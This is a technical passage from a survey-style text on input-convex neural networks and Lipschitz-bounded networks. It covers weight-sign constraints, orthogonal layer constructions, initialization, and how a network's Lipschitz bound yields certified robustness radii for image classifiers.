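and its output is $f(x)=z_k$. All entries of the matrices $W_i$ must be non-negative, and every activation $g_i$ must be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The direct weights $V_i$ and the biases $b_i$ can have any sign. Many implementations leave out the last activation so that the output can be negative. Ten years on, *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) still uses this recursion.

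The proof is by induction on the layers. The first layer applies a convex function to an affine one, so every entry of $z_1$ is convex in $x$. Now suppose every entry of $z_i$ is convex. Each entry of $W_iz_i$ is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, which is convex because multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number preserves its direction. Adding the affine term $V_ix+b_i$ preserves convexity, whatever the signs of the entries of $V_i$ and $b_i$. Since $g_i$ is convex and non-decreasing, every entry of $z_{i+1}$ is convex by the composition rule for convex functions.

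The first activation only has to be convex because it acts on an affine function. *Scalable Computations of Wasserstein Barycenter via Input Convex Neural Networks* (2020) states the conditions in this weaker form, which allows squaring in the first layer but not in later ones.

### A network with two hidden units

Take one input and one hidden unit in each of two layers:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_1+x).$$

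The slope of $f$ is 0 up to $x=0$, then 1 up to $x=1$, and 3 after that. The slope never decreases, so $f$ is convex. The table shows what happens when one of the two weights in the second layer changes sign.

| Weight on $z_1$ | Direct weight on $x$ | $f(-1)$ | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(2)$ | $f(3)$ | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
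| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

With a weight of $-2$ on the hidden unit, the function is not convex, because its graph peaks at $x=1$, where the value 1 exceeds the average of the values at 0 and 2. With a weight of $-1$ on the direct connection, the graph becomes a bowl with a flat bottom, so the function is still convex but no longer monotone.

A network can have a negative weight on a hidden unit and still be convex. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a network with one hidden layer, a negative weight breaks convexity whenever the unit has a kink that no other unit shares. With two hidden layers, a later ReLU can restore convexity. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is convex. The sign rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as it was for monotone networks.

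The flat bottom in the last row means that every $x$ from 0 to 2 is a minimizer. A designer who needs a single minimizer can add a small multiple of $\|x\|^2$ to the output, an option that *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) mentions. Smooth activations alone may not guarantee a single minimizer. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a strictly convex, increasing activation makes the network strictly convex, but such an activation applied to $x_1$ alone is still constant in $x_2$.

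### What the direct connections do

In an ordinary network, hidden units can pass the input on unchanged because $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. An input-convex network cannot do this subtraction, because its weights on hidden units must be non-negative. If it also has no direct connections from the input to later layers, its output is a constant plus a non-negative combination of ReLU units, so it never falls below that constant. Such a network cannot represent even $f(x)=x$ on the whole real line.

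On a bounded range, a network without direct connections from the input to later layers can still represent the same functions, but it needs more units. If every input lies between $-10$ and 10, the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(10-x)$ always output $x+10$ and $10-x$. Later layers can copy these values, and their biases can subtract the 10s. This takes two extra units per input in every hidden layer, or 40 per layer for 20 inputs, and the network has to learn these weights during training.

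### Convex in some inputs, unrestricted in the others

A heating controller receives the outdoor temperature $s$ and has to choose the power $a$. It searches only over $a$, so the cost should be convex in $a$. Requiring convexity in $s$ as well would restrict the model for no benefit.

For such cases, Amos, Xu and Kolter designed the *partially input-convex network*. An ordinary network processes $s$ and supplies three vectors to each layer of a second network, which processes $a$:

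$$z_{i+1}=g_i\big(W_i\,(z_i\circ p_i(s))+V_i\,(a\circ q_i(s))+r_i(s)\big).$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of $W_i$ are non-negative, and a ReLU keeps the entries of $p_i(s)$ non-negative too. The entries of $q_i(s)$ and $r_i(s)$ can have any sign. Once $s$ is fixed, all three vectors are constants and the formula reduces to the earlier recursion in $a$. The controller therefore gets a different convex function of power for each outdoor temperature.

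For example, let $h(s)$ be an ordinary network that predicts the ideal power. The cost

$$|a-h(s)|=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-h(s))+\mathrm{ReLU}(h(s)-a)$$

is convex in $a$ for every $s$, but not in $s$. With $h(s)=s^2$ and $a=1$ it is $|1-s^2|$, which has a hump at $s=0$.

Amos and colleagues also use the design in reinforcement learning, where a Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. They model the negative Q-function as convex in the action, so the best action is the minimizer of a convex function. An older method, normalized advantage functions, makes the Q-function quadratic in the action. A formula then gives the best action, whereas a general convex network needs a search at every decision but can represent more functions.

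For a ReLU network, that search is a linear program in principle, but Amos and colleagues considered this impractical and used gradients instead. The function is made of linear pieces, so its slope does not shrink near the minimum, and plain gradient descent has no signal to stop. Convexity provides one because a tangent plane never rises above the function. At any action, the highest tangent plane found so far gives a lower bound on the cost, so that action can improve on the best cost found by no more than the gap between that cost and the bound. The *bundle entropy method* of Amos and colleagues builds on such bounds, and they typically ran it for five iterations.

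In one experiment, an input-convex network received the left half of a photographed face and predicted the right half by minimization. The mean squared error was 833 with the bundle entropy method and 872 with gradient descent. Without the convexity constraint, gradient descent reached 851. On this data set of only 400 images, the choice of minimization method thus mattered at least as much as the constraint.

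Planning several steps ahead requires a further restriction, because the planner feeds each predicted state back into the network and the composition rule then applies to the whole network. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) therefore requires the direct weights to be non-negative as well, which makes the model monotone again. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (2023) instead trains a convex network to estimate the total future cost from each state, so the controller has to look only one step ahead. If the next state is an affine function of the action, this future cost is convex in the action, whatever the signs of the direct weights.

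### Training with non-negative weights

Although the network is convex in its input, its training error is still a non-convex function of the weights, so gradient descent can end at a poor solution.

Input-convex networks keep the weights on hidden units non-negative in the same ways as monotone networks. Amos and colleagues clip them. By default, the optimal transport library OTT-JAX computes each weight with the softplus function $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive (*Source code for ott.neural.networks.icnn*). Some researchers only penalize negative weights, which makes convexity a soft constraint, so the proof no longer applies.

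Standard initialization works poorly for these networks. It draws random weights centered on zero, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, which keeps activations at a similar size from layer to layer. With non-negative weights, the activations can grow instead. Suppose each layer has 100 units, with no biases or direct connections, and its weights are the absolute values of the usual starting weights for ReLU, which have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}\approx0.14$. The average weight is then about 0.113, so each layer multiplies the average activation by about 11.3. After five layers, it has grown by a factor of more than 180,000.

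In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) describe a second effect. All units in a layer add up the same activations with positive weights, so their values tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between units cannot be zero unless the average weight is zero, and at a correlation of 1 every unit would carry the same signal. They aim for a correlation of one half as a compromise.

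Their method starts each bias at minus the expected sum of the weighted terms, much as You and colleagues do in deep lattice networks. It draws the weights from a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers. For 100 units, their formulas give a mean weight of about 0.018, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bias of about $-0.74$. Most weights therefore start very close to zero, and a few are much larger. (Their final list of formulas omits the minus sign of the bias, although the derivation includes it.)

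Hoedt and Klambauer tested the new initialization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With standard initialization, convex networks could not reach as low a training loss as an ordinary network, whether or not they had direct connections. With the new initialization and no direct connections, they trained much like the ordinary network and almost matched its test accuracy. On twelve tasks of predicting whether a molecule is toxic, the new initialization raised the average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, from 78.3% to 80.6%.

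Hoedt and Klambauer conclude that direct connections might not be necessary, although Amos and colleagues introduced them to give the network more representational power. The two findings are compatible if the data lie in a bounded range, where hidden units can carry the input. Hoedt and Klambauer's experiments cover only fully connected networks, and they report that they did not get good results with convolutional ones. *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) attributes the poor convergence of earlier convex networks to bad initialization and adopts Hoedt and Klambauer's initialization method. OTT-JAX offers this method as an option that is off by default, and includes direct connections unless the user removes them.

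### Other convex architectures

The simplest alternative is the largest of several affine functions,

$$f(x)=\max_{1\le j\le m}(a_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

A maximum of affine functions is Sill's min-max network with a single group and no sign constraints. It is convex for all parameter values, but each affine function adds at most one flat piece. A layer of ReLU units can produce many more pieces. Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, calculates that the sum of $N$ such units with $d$ inputs can have $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N}{j}$ pieces, which is 56 for ten units and two inputs.

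An input-convex network can reproduce any such maximum exactly, because $\max(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+v$. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (Park and Kim, 2026) applies this identity once per layer, so one hidden unit per layer is enough. The direct connections supply the affine functions one at a time.

A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* replaces each weight with a trainable function of one variable and adds up the results. In *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, Deschatre and Warin (2026) make each of these functions piecewise linear, storing its first slope and the change from each slope to the next. They replace negative changes with zero, so the slopes never fall and the function is convex. For example, a first slope of $-1$ followed by changes of 1 and 2 gives the slopes $-1$, 0 and 2. From the second layer on, the first slope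 must also be non-negative, which makes the layer non-decreasing. These functions resemble the calibrators of lattice networks, but the ordering constraint applies to their slopes rather than their values.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold version of the input-convex network can be about as accurate as the ordinary one with fewer parameters, but it trains more slowly. On a convex test function with three inputs, the best ordinary network had 105,284 parameters and a mean squared error of $9.4\times10^{-5}$. A Kolmogorov–Arnold version with 19,680 parameters reached $1.1\times10^{-4}$, a difference within the variation between runs, but each training step took almost four times as long. Deschatre and Warin also built a version from cubic curves, which has a smoother gradient but needs even more computation.

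### Weaker properties than convexity

Some functions are not convex but have a known relation to a convex one. A *semiconvex* function becomes convex when a suitable multiple of $\|x\|^2$ is added to it, so Park and Kim train an input-convex network $F$ and subtract a fixed quadratic:

$$f(x)=F(x)-\frac{\rho}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

With $F(x)=x^4$ and $\rho=2$, this gives $x^4-x^2$, which has two local minima. The network still limits how sharply the function can curve downward, but a search for the minimum of such a function can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

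A function is *quasiconvex* if, for every level $t$, the inputs with $f(x)\le t$ form a convex set. An example is $\sqrt{|x|}$, which has a single valley but is not convex. Park and Kim combine input-convex networks $F_i$ with one-dimensional monotone networks $\varphi_i$:

$$f(x)=\max_i\,\varphi_i(F_i(x)).$$

Applying a non-decreasing $\varphi_i$ to $F_i$ changes the heights of its contour lines but not their shapes. Taking the maximum intersects the functions' convex sublevel sets, and the intersection of convex sets is convex. The resulting function has no separate valleys, but it can have flat steps where gradient descent stalls.

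Park and Kim also compared construction with a soft constraint. They trained networks of about 14,000 parameters to solve a differential equation whose solution is convex, and measured the smallest curvature at 512 test points. In two dimensions, the smallest curvature averaged $-0.70$ for an ordinary network, $-0.12$ for one with a penalty on negative curvature and $+0.31$ for the input-convex network. The input-convex network also had less than half the penalized network's combined error in values and slopes. The convex solution favours the input-convex network, and each result averages only three runs. In some of their experiments on the weaker properties, the penalized networks were more accurate.

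### Transport maps and materials

Outside control, a major use of input-convex networks is optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If the cost is the squared distance, the best map is the gradient of a convex function (Brenier's theorem). For example, the gradient of $x^2/2+3x$ is $x+3$, which moves everything three units to the right. Researchers can therefore train an input-convex network and use its gradient as the map, for instance to average several distributions or to generate molecules. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so the map sends that whole region to a single point. Smooth activations or an added quadratic term avoid this. In mechanics, engineers use convex networks to learn how much energy a material stores when it deforms.

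Convexity in the deformation is too strict for many materials. The usual requirement is *polyconvexity*, meaning the energy is a convex function of the deformation matrix's minors: its entries, the determinants of its smaller square blocks, and its full determinant. For a diagonal matrix with entries $x_1$ and $x_2$, the determinant $x_1x_2$ is not convex in the entries, but it is one of the minors, so a polyconvex energy may include it. A designer can compute the minors and feed them to an input-convex network. Together with conditions on how fast the energy grows, polyconvexity ensures that a state of lowest energy exists.

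For small deformations, Gammer considers a variant in which the energy must also be non-increasing in the second-order minors. The obvious solution is to restrict the signs of the direct weights on those minors, but he proves that a ReLU network restricted in this way cannot approximate every such function. His counterexample comes down to

$$m(u,v)=\max(-2u-v,\,-u-2v).$$

This function is convex and falls in both $u$ and $v$. To compute the maximum with a ReLU, the network would need either $v-u$ or $u-v$, and each has a positive weight on one of the inputs. Greater depth does not help, because every restricted network $F$ satisfies $F(0,0)+F(1,1)\ge F(1,0)+F(0,1)$. For $m$, the left side is $-3$ and the right side is $-2$, so the network must be wrong by at least $\frac14$ at one or more of these four points. Gammer replaces ReLU with the maximum of two neurons, which compares the two terms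 without subtracting them. The maximum is convex and non-decreasing, so both guarantees still hold, and he proves that the new network can approximate every energy of this kind.

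## How a Lipschitz bound is enforced and turned into a certificate

Monotone and convex networks restrict the signs of their weights, while Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much each layer can stretch a vector. Lipschitz-bounded networks are mainly used for image classification, where an attacker can often change the predicted class by altering the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A known Lipschitz constant makes it possible to compute, for each image, a distance within which no change to the pixels can alter the predicted class.

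### The product bound and why it is loose

In an affine layer, the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted:

$$\|(Wx+b)-(Wy+b)\|=\|W(x-y)\|\le\|W\|\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Applying the composition rule once per layer gives a bound for a network $F$ with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_K$ and ReLU activations:

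$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)\le\|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The bound can be far too high even without activations. Take the two layers

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ each have a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but $BA$ is the identity matrix, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound would be tight only if both layers stretched some vector by 2, and $B$ shrinks the direction that $A$ stretches.

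In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found that their bound for an image classifier trained in the usual way was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The search may have missed steeper points, so the true overestimate could be smaller. Computing the exact constant is not a practical alternative because the problem is NP-hard, according to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025).

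Dividing each matrix by its norm lowers the bound to 1 but doesn't make it tight. The layers become $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.25,\,1)$. Their product shrinks every vector to a quarter of its length, so the network's output changes only a quarter as fast as the bound permits.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector. All their singular values are 1, so no layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the same as the bound.

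Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that some networks' weight matrices can be made orthogonal without changing the function the network computes. This holds when the matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and the function's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Each matrix can then be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1. If a matrix isn't square, this means that its rows or its columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

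### A penalty in the loss

*Parseval Networks* (2017) controls the Lipschitz constant by regularization. For each weight matrix, the training loss includes the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this term alone, with the right step size, is a known method for finding orthogonal matrices, the Björck–Bowie iteration:

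$$W\leftarrow W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-W^\top W\big)\Big).$$

Successive correction steps raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. During training, however, updates that reduce the classification loss keep moving the weights away from orthogonality, and computing time allows only a few correction steps per update. The matrices therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and some singular values may be above 1. If each of ten layers has a norm of 1.05, the product of the norms is 1.63.

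This is a soft constraint, but the trained network can still give valid certificates if the designer computes upper bounds on the norms after training and uses their product in place of 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues certify their networks this way. The designer has to repeat the calculation after retraining, as with post-hoc verification.

### Weights computed from free parameters

Most designs train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and compute the layer's weights from it, much as a monotone network can train $z$ and use $|z|$ as the weight. After training, the program can usually compute the weights once and store them, so predictions take no longer than in an ordinary network.

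**Spectral normalization** divides a matrix by its spectral norm. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced it for a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The program estimates the norm by power iteration, starting from a random vector $u$:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \|W\|\approx u^\top Wv.$$

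Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, starting along $(1,1)$, the estimate is 1.944 after one round and 1.9998 after two. Since weights change little between training steps, the program can keep $u$ from the previous step and run one round per step. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1 after division. Dividing by the exact norm would make the largest singular value 1, but the others could still be much smaller.

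The **Cayley transform** produces an orthogonal matrix. It first forms $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning $A^\top=-A$, and then computes

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists. If $(I+A)x=0$, then $\|x\|^2=-x^\top Ax$, and $x^\top Ax$ is zero for every skew-symmetric $A$, so $x=0$. To check orthogonality, multiply $W$ by its transpose:

$$W^\top W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}=I.$$

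The two middle factors commute because both are built from $A$, and everything then cancels. For $A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.

The **matrix exponential** also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. It is the infinite series

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2}+\frac{A^3}{6}+\cdots,$$

and $\exp(A)^\top\exp(A)=\exp(-A)\exp(A)=I$. For two inputs, $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by some angle $t$. A program that stops after the quadratic term stretches every vector by $\sqrt{1+t^4/4}$. This is 12% too much at an angle of one radian but only one part in ten million at 0.03 radians.

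**Almost-orthogonal layers** give up exact orthogonality for a cheaper calculation. They divide each column of $\theta$ by a number computed from its overlaps with all columns:

$$W=\theta D^{-1/2},\qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j\big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big|.$$

Each diagonal entry of $D-\theta^\top\theta$ is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so $\|\theta z\|^2\le z^\top Dz$ for every $z$. Setting $z=D^{-1/2}x$ gives $\|Wx\|\le\|x\|$. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, $W$ is exactly orthogonal. For example, $\theta=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ gives the identity. For $\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the singular values of $W$ are 1 and 0.41, so the layer never enlarges a vector but shrinks some.

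The **block reflector** comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They train a matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows and use

$$W=I-2P,\qquad P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, and $W$ reverses the part of a vector that lies in that space. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2=P$. Since $P$ is also symmetric,

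$$W^\top W=(I-2P)^2=I-4P+4P=I.$$

If $V$ is the single column $(1,1)$, then $W$ sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,-x_1)$. The columns of $V$ must be linearly independent, or the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. The formula produces only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so it can't produce a 90-degree rotation. Even so, Lai and colleagues found that deep networks built from such layers performed about as well as other orthogonal networks.

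### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum $x+g(x)$ can have a constant of 2, so the bound for 20 such layers exceeds a million. The weighted average $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)g(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, keeps the constant at or below 1. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of Lipschitz-bounded layers, includes this option. However, the two terms can cancel. For example, if $g(x)=-x$ and $\alpha=\frac12$, the output is always zero.

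The **convex potential layer** builds the activation into the residual connection:

$$f(x)=x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b).$$

The subtracted term is a multiple of the gradient of a convex function, which keeps the layer from increasing the distance between any two inputs. At any point without a kink, the derivative of $f$ is $I-2\,\theta^\top S\theta/\|\theta\|^2$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top S\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|^2$, so those of the derivative lie between $-1$ and 1. The derivative is symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1.

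The formula needs the norm of $\theta$, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. A later version, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, avoids this estimate by using the diagonal matrix $D$ from the almost-orthogonal layer: $f(x)=x-2\theta D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b)$.

### Steps along the set of orthogonal matrices

The optimizer can also keep the weights orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step subtracts a matrix from $W$, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. The optimizer instead converts the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix $\Delta$ and updates the weights by multiplication:

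$$W\leftarrow W\exp(\Delta).$$

Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Computing the full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow, but large networks need small learning rates, so $\Delta$ is usually small. *LipNeXt* therefore stops the series after the second, third or fourth power, depending on the size of $\Delta$, and computes the full exponential only for large updates.

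The errors still add up. If each step introduced an error of one part in ten million, always in the same direction, 100,000 steps would stretch a vector by about 1%. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, a full pass through the training data. Between these resets, the matrices are only approximately orthogonal.

As with the projection step in lattices, this guarantee depends on the training program. If someone fine-tunes the network with a standard optimizer, the weight matrices will stop being orthogonal, whereas a Cayley layer stays orthogonal under any optimizer.

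The table shows which methods keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 for all values of the trainable parameters, ignoring rounding errors.

| Method | Where the constraint acts | Singular values of $W$ | Exact for every setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Loss | Close to 1 | No |
| Spectral normalization | Parameters | Largest is 1 | Only with the exact norm |
| Cayley transform | Parameters | All 1 | Yes |
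| Matrix exponential | Parameters | All 1 | Yes with the full series, approximate if truncated |
| Almost-orthogonal scaling | Parameters | At most 1 | Yes, unless a column of $\theta$ is zero |
| Block reflector | Parameters | All 1 | Yes, if the columns of $V$ are independent |
| Convex potential layer | Parameters | Not a linear layer | Only with the exact norm of $\theta$ |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer | Parameters | Not a linear layer | Yes, unless a column of $\theta$ is zero |
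| Steps along the orthogonal matrices | Optimizer | All 1 | No, only for weights the optimizer reaches; approximate in LipNeXt between resets |

### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with 64 channels (64 numbers per pixel) has 65,536 entries, so the matrix has about 4.3 billion, all determined by the 36,864 weights of a 3-by-3 kernel. Making the full matrix orthogonal directly would generally produce a matrix that is no longer a convolution with a small kernel.

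Normalizing the kernel to length 1 doesn't guarantee that the convolution has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because neighbouring positions overlap. For example, a kernel that adds each number in a row to its neighbour and divides by $\sqrt2$ is the vector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which has length 1. But it turns a row of ones into a row of $\sqrt2$'s, so the convolution has a constant of $\sqrt2$. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the convolution's norm lies between the norm of the reshaped kernel and $\sqrt n$ times that norm, where $n$ depends on the overlap.

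For spectral normalization, *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) runs power iteration on the convolution itself. It replaces the two matrix products in each iteration with a convolution and its transpose, so the program never builds the large matrix that represents the convolution.

Orthogonal convolutions are harder to construct. One approach uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. If a convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, it acts on each frequency separately. With 64 channels, there is one 64-by-64 matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform or the block reflector can make each matrix orthogonal. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, so the whole convolution is then orthogonal. Every such layer has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, including at test time.

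Skew orthogonal convolutions apply the matrix exponential to the convolution and truncate the series. Another method, LOT, computes $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ for each frequency, approximating the inverse square root iteratively. Lai and colleagues report that this approximation can fail even in 64-bit arithmetic. With a common choice of initial weights, it produced a layer that wasn't orthogonal.

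A designer can also build an orthogonal convolution by chaining small ones, with kernels of 1 by 2 and 2 by 1. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* extends this to strided convolutions, which shrink the image by moving the kernel several pixels at a time. If the kernel is as wide as its stride, neighbouring positions don't overlap, so the convolution is orthogonal whenever the reshaped kernel is. The method merges such a kernel with a chain of small ones. The paper reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with an unconstrained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

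LipNeXt moves some channels one pixel left, right, up or down and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It uses no convolutions and no attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. The theorem requires a kernel that is small compared with the image, a condition they do not state. For example, on a row of three pixels that wraps around, the kernel $(-\frac13,\frac23,\frac23)$ also preserves lengths.

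### Why sorting replaces ReLU

ReLU never enlarges a change, but it can erase one. If a unit's input is negative, a small change to that input has no effect on the output. This is a problem for functions that need a slope of 1 or $-1$ everywhere, such as the absolute value. An ordinary network computes it as

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer sends $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and the second adds its two inputs. Each has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both layers by $\sqrt2$ makes the bound 1, but the network then computes $\frac12|x|$.

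Anil and colleagues prove that a network of any depth with spectral norms of at most 1 and elementwise monotone activations, such as ReLU, can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. The gradient cannot grow as it passes back through the layers, so to keep length 1 it must not shrink at any layer. ReLU preserves the gradient's length only if every unit that affects the output is active, in which case ReLU acts as the identity on those units.

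They solve this by sorting values, as the monotone networks of Nolte and colleagues also do. As defined in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), the GroupSort activation divides a layer's units into groups of equal size and sorts the numbers in each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns $(a,b)$ into $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. At any point without ties, sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of every small change to them.

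MaxMin lets a norm-constrained network compute the absolute value exactly. The first layer sends $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, and MaxMin turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$. A last layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, and the output has slope $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at $x=0$.

MaxMin can also be built from absolute values, because $\max(a,b)=\frac12(a+b+|a-b|)$. Hu and colleagues show that MaxMin is the same as a rotation, an absolute value on half of the units and a rotation back. LipNeXt therefore applies absolute values directly, by default to three quarters of the channels.

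ReLU is unsuitable only for plain stacks of layers. For example, the residual convex potential layer with $\theta=1$ and $b=0$ is $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which has a slope of 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies which functions such residual networks can approximate.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $F_y$ be the highest score for an image $x$, and $F_j$ the score of any other class. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ has to make $F_j$ overtake $F_y$. Suppose the perturbation lowers $F_y$ by $a$ and raises $F_j$ by $b$. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, then

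$$a^2+b^2\le\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|^2\le L^2\|\delta\|^2.$$

For a given $a^2+b^2$, the sum $a+b$ is largest when $a=b$, which gives $a+b\le\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction cannot change as long as this is less than the gap $F_y-F_j$. The runner-up has the smallest gap, so the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a gap of 0.42 and $L=1$, the radius is $0.42/\sqrt2\approx0.297$. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The prediction is certified at the first two radii but not at the third, which would require a gap of about 0.599. With $L=4$, the bound for the two diagonal matrices, the radius would be 0.074 and the prediction would not be certified at any of the three.

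These are small changes. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, each changes by less than one step.

The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case for two scores, but using the last layer's weights can give a tighter bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute a constant $L'$ for the network without its last layer. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $L'\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length $\sqrt2$, as before. If the angle between them is 60 degrees instead, their difference has length 1 and, with $L'=1$, a gap of 0.42 gives a radius of 0.42, just short of 108/255. The program has to check every competing class, because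 the runner-up may no longer be the class that gives the smallest radius.

For perturbations measured by the largest change to any single value, the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, provided $L$ uses the same measure for inputs and scores. (Anil and colleagues print a weaker condition, requiring the gap to exceed only half the constant times the radius, apparently by a slip.)

### Training for a larger gap

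A large gap does not show that a prediction is robust if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

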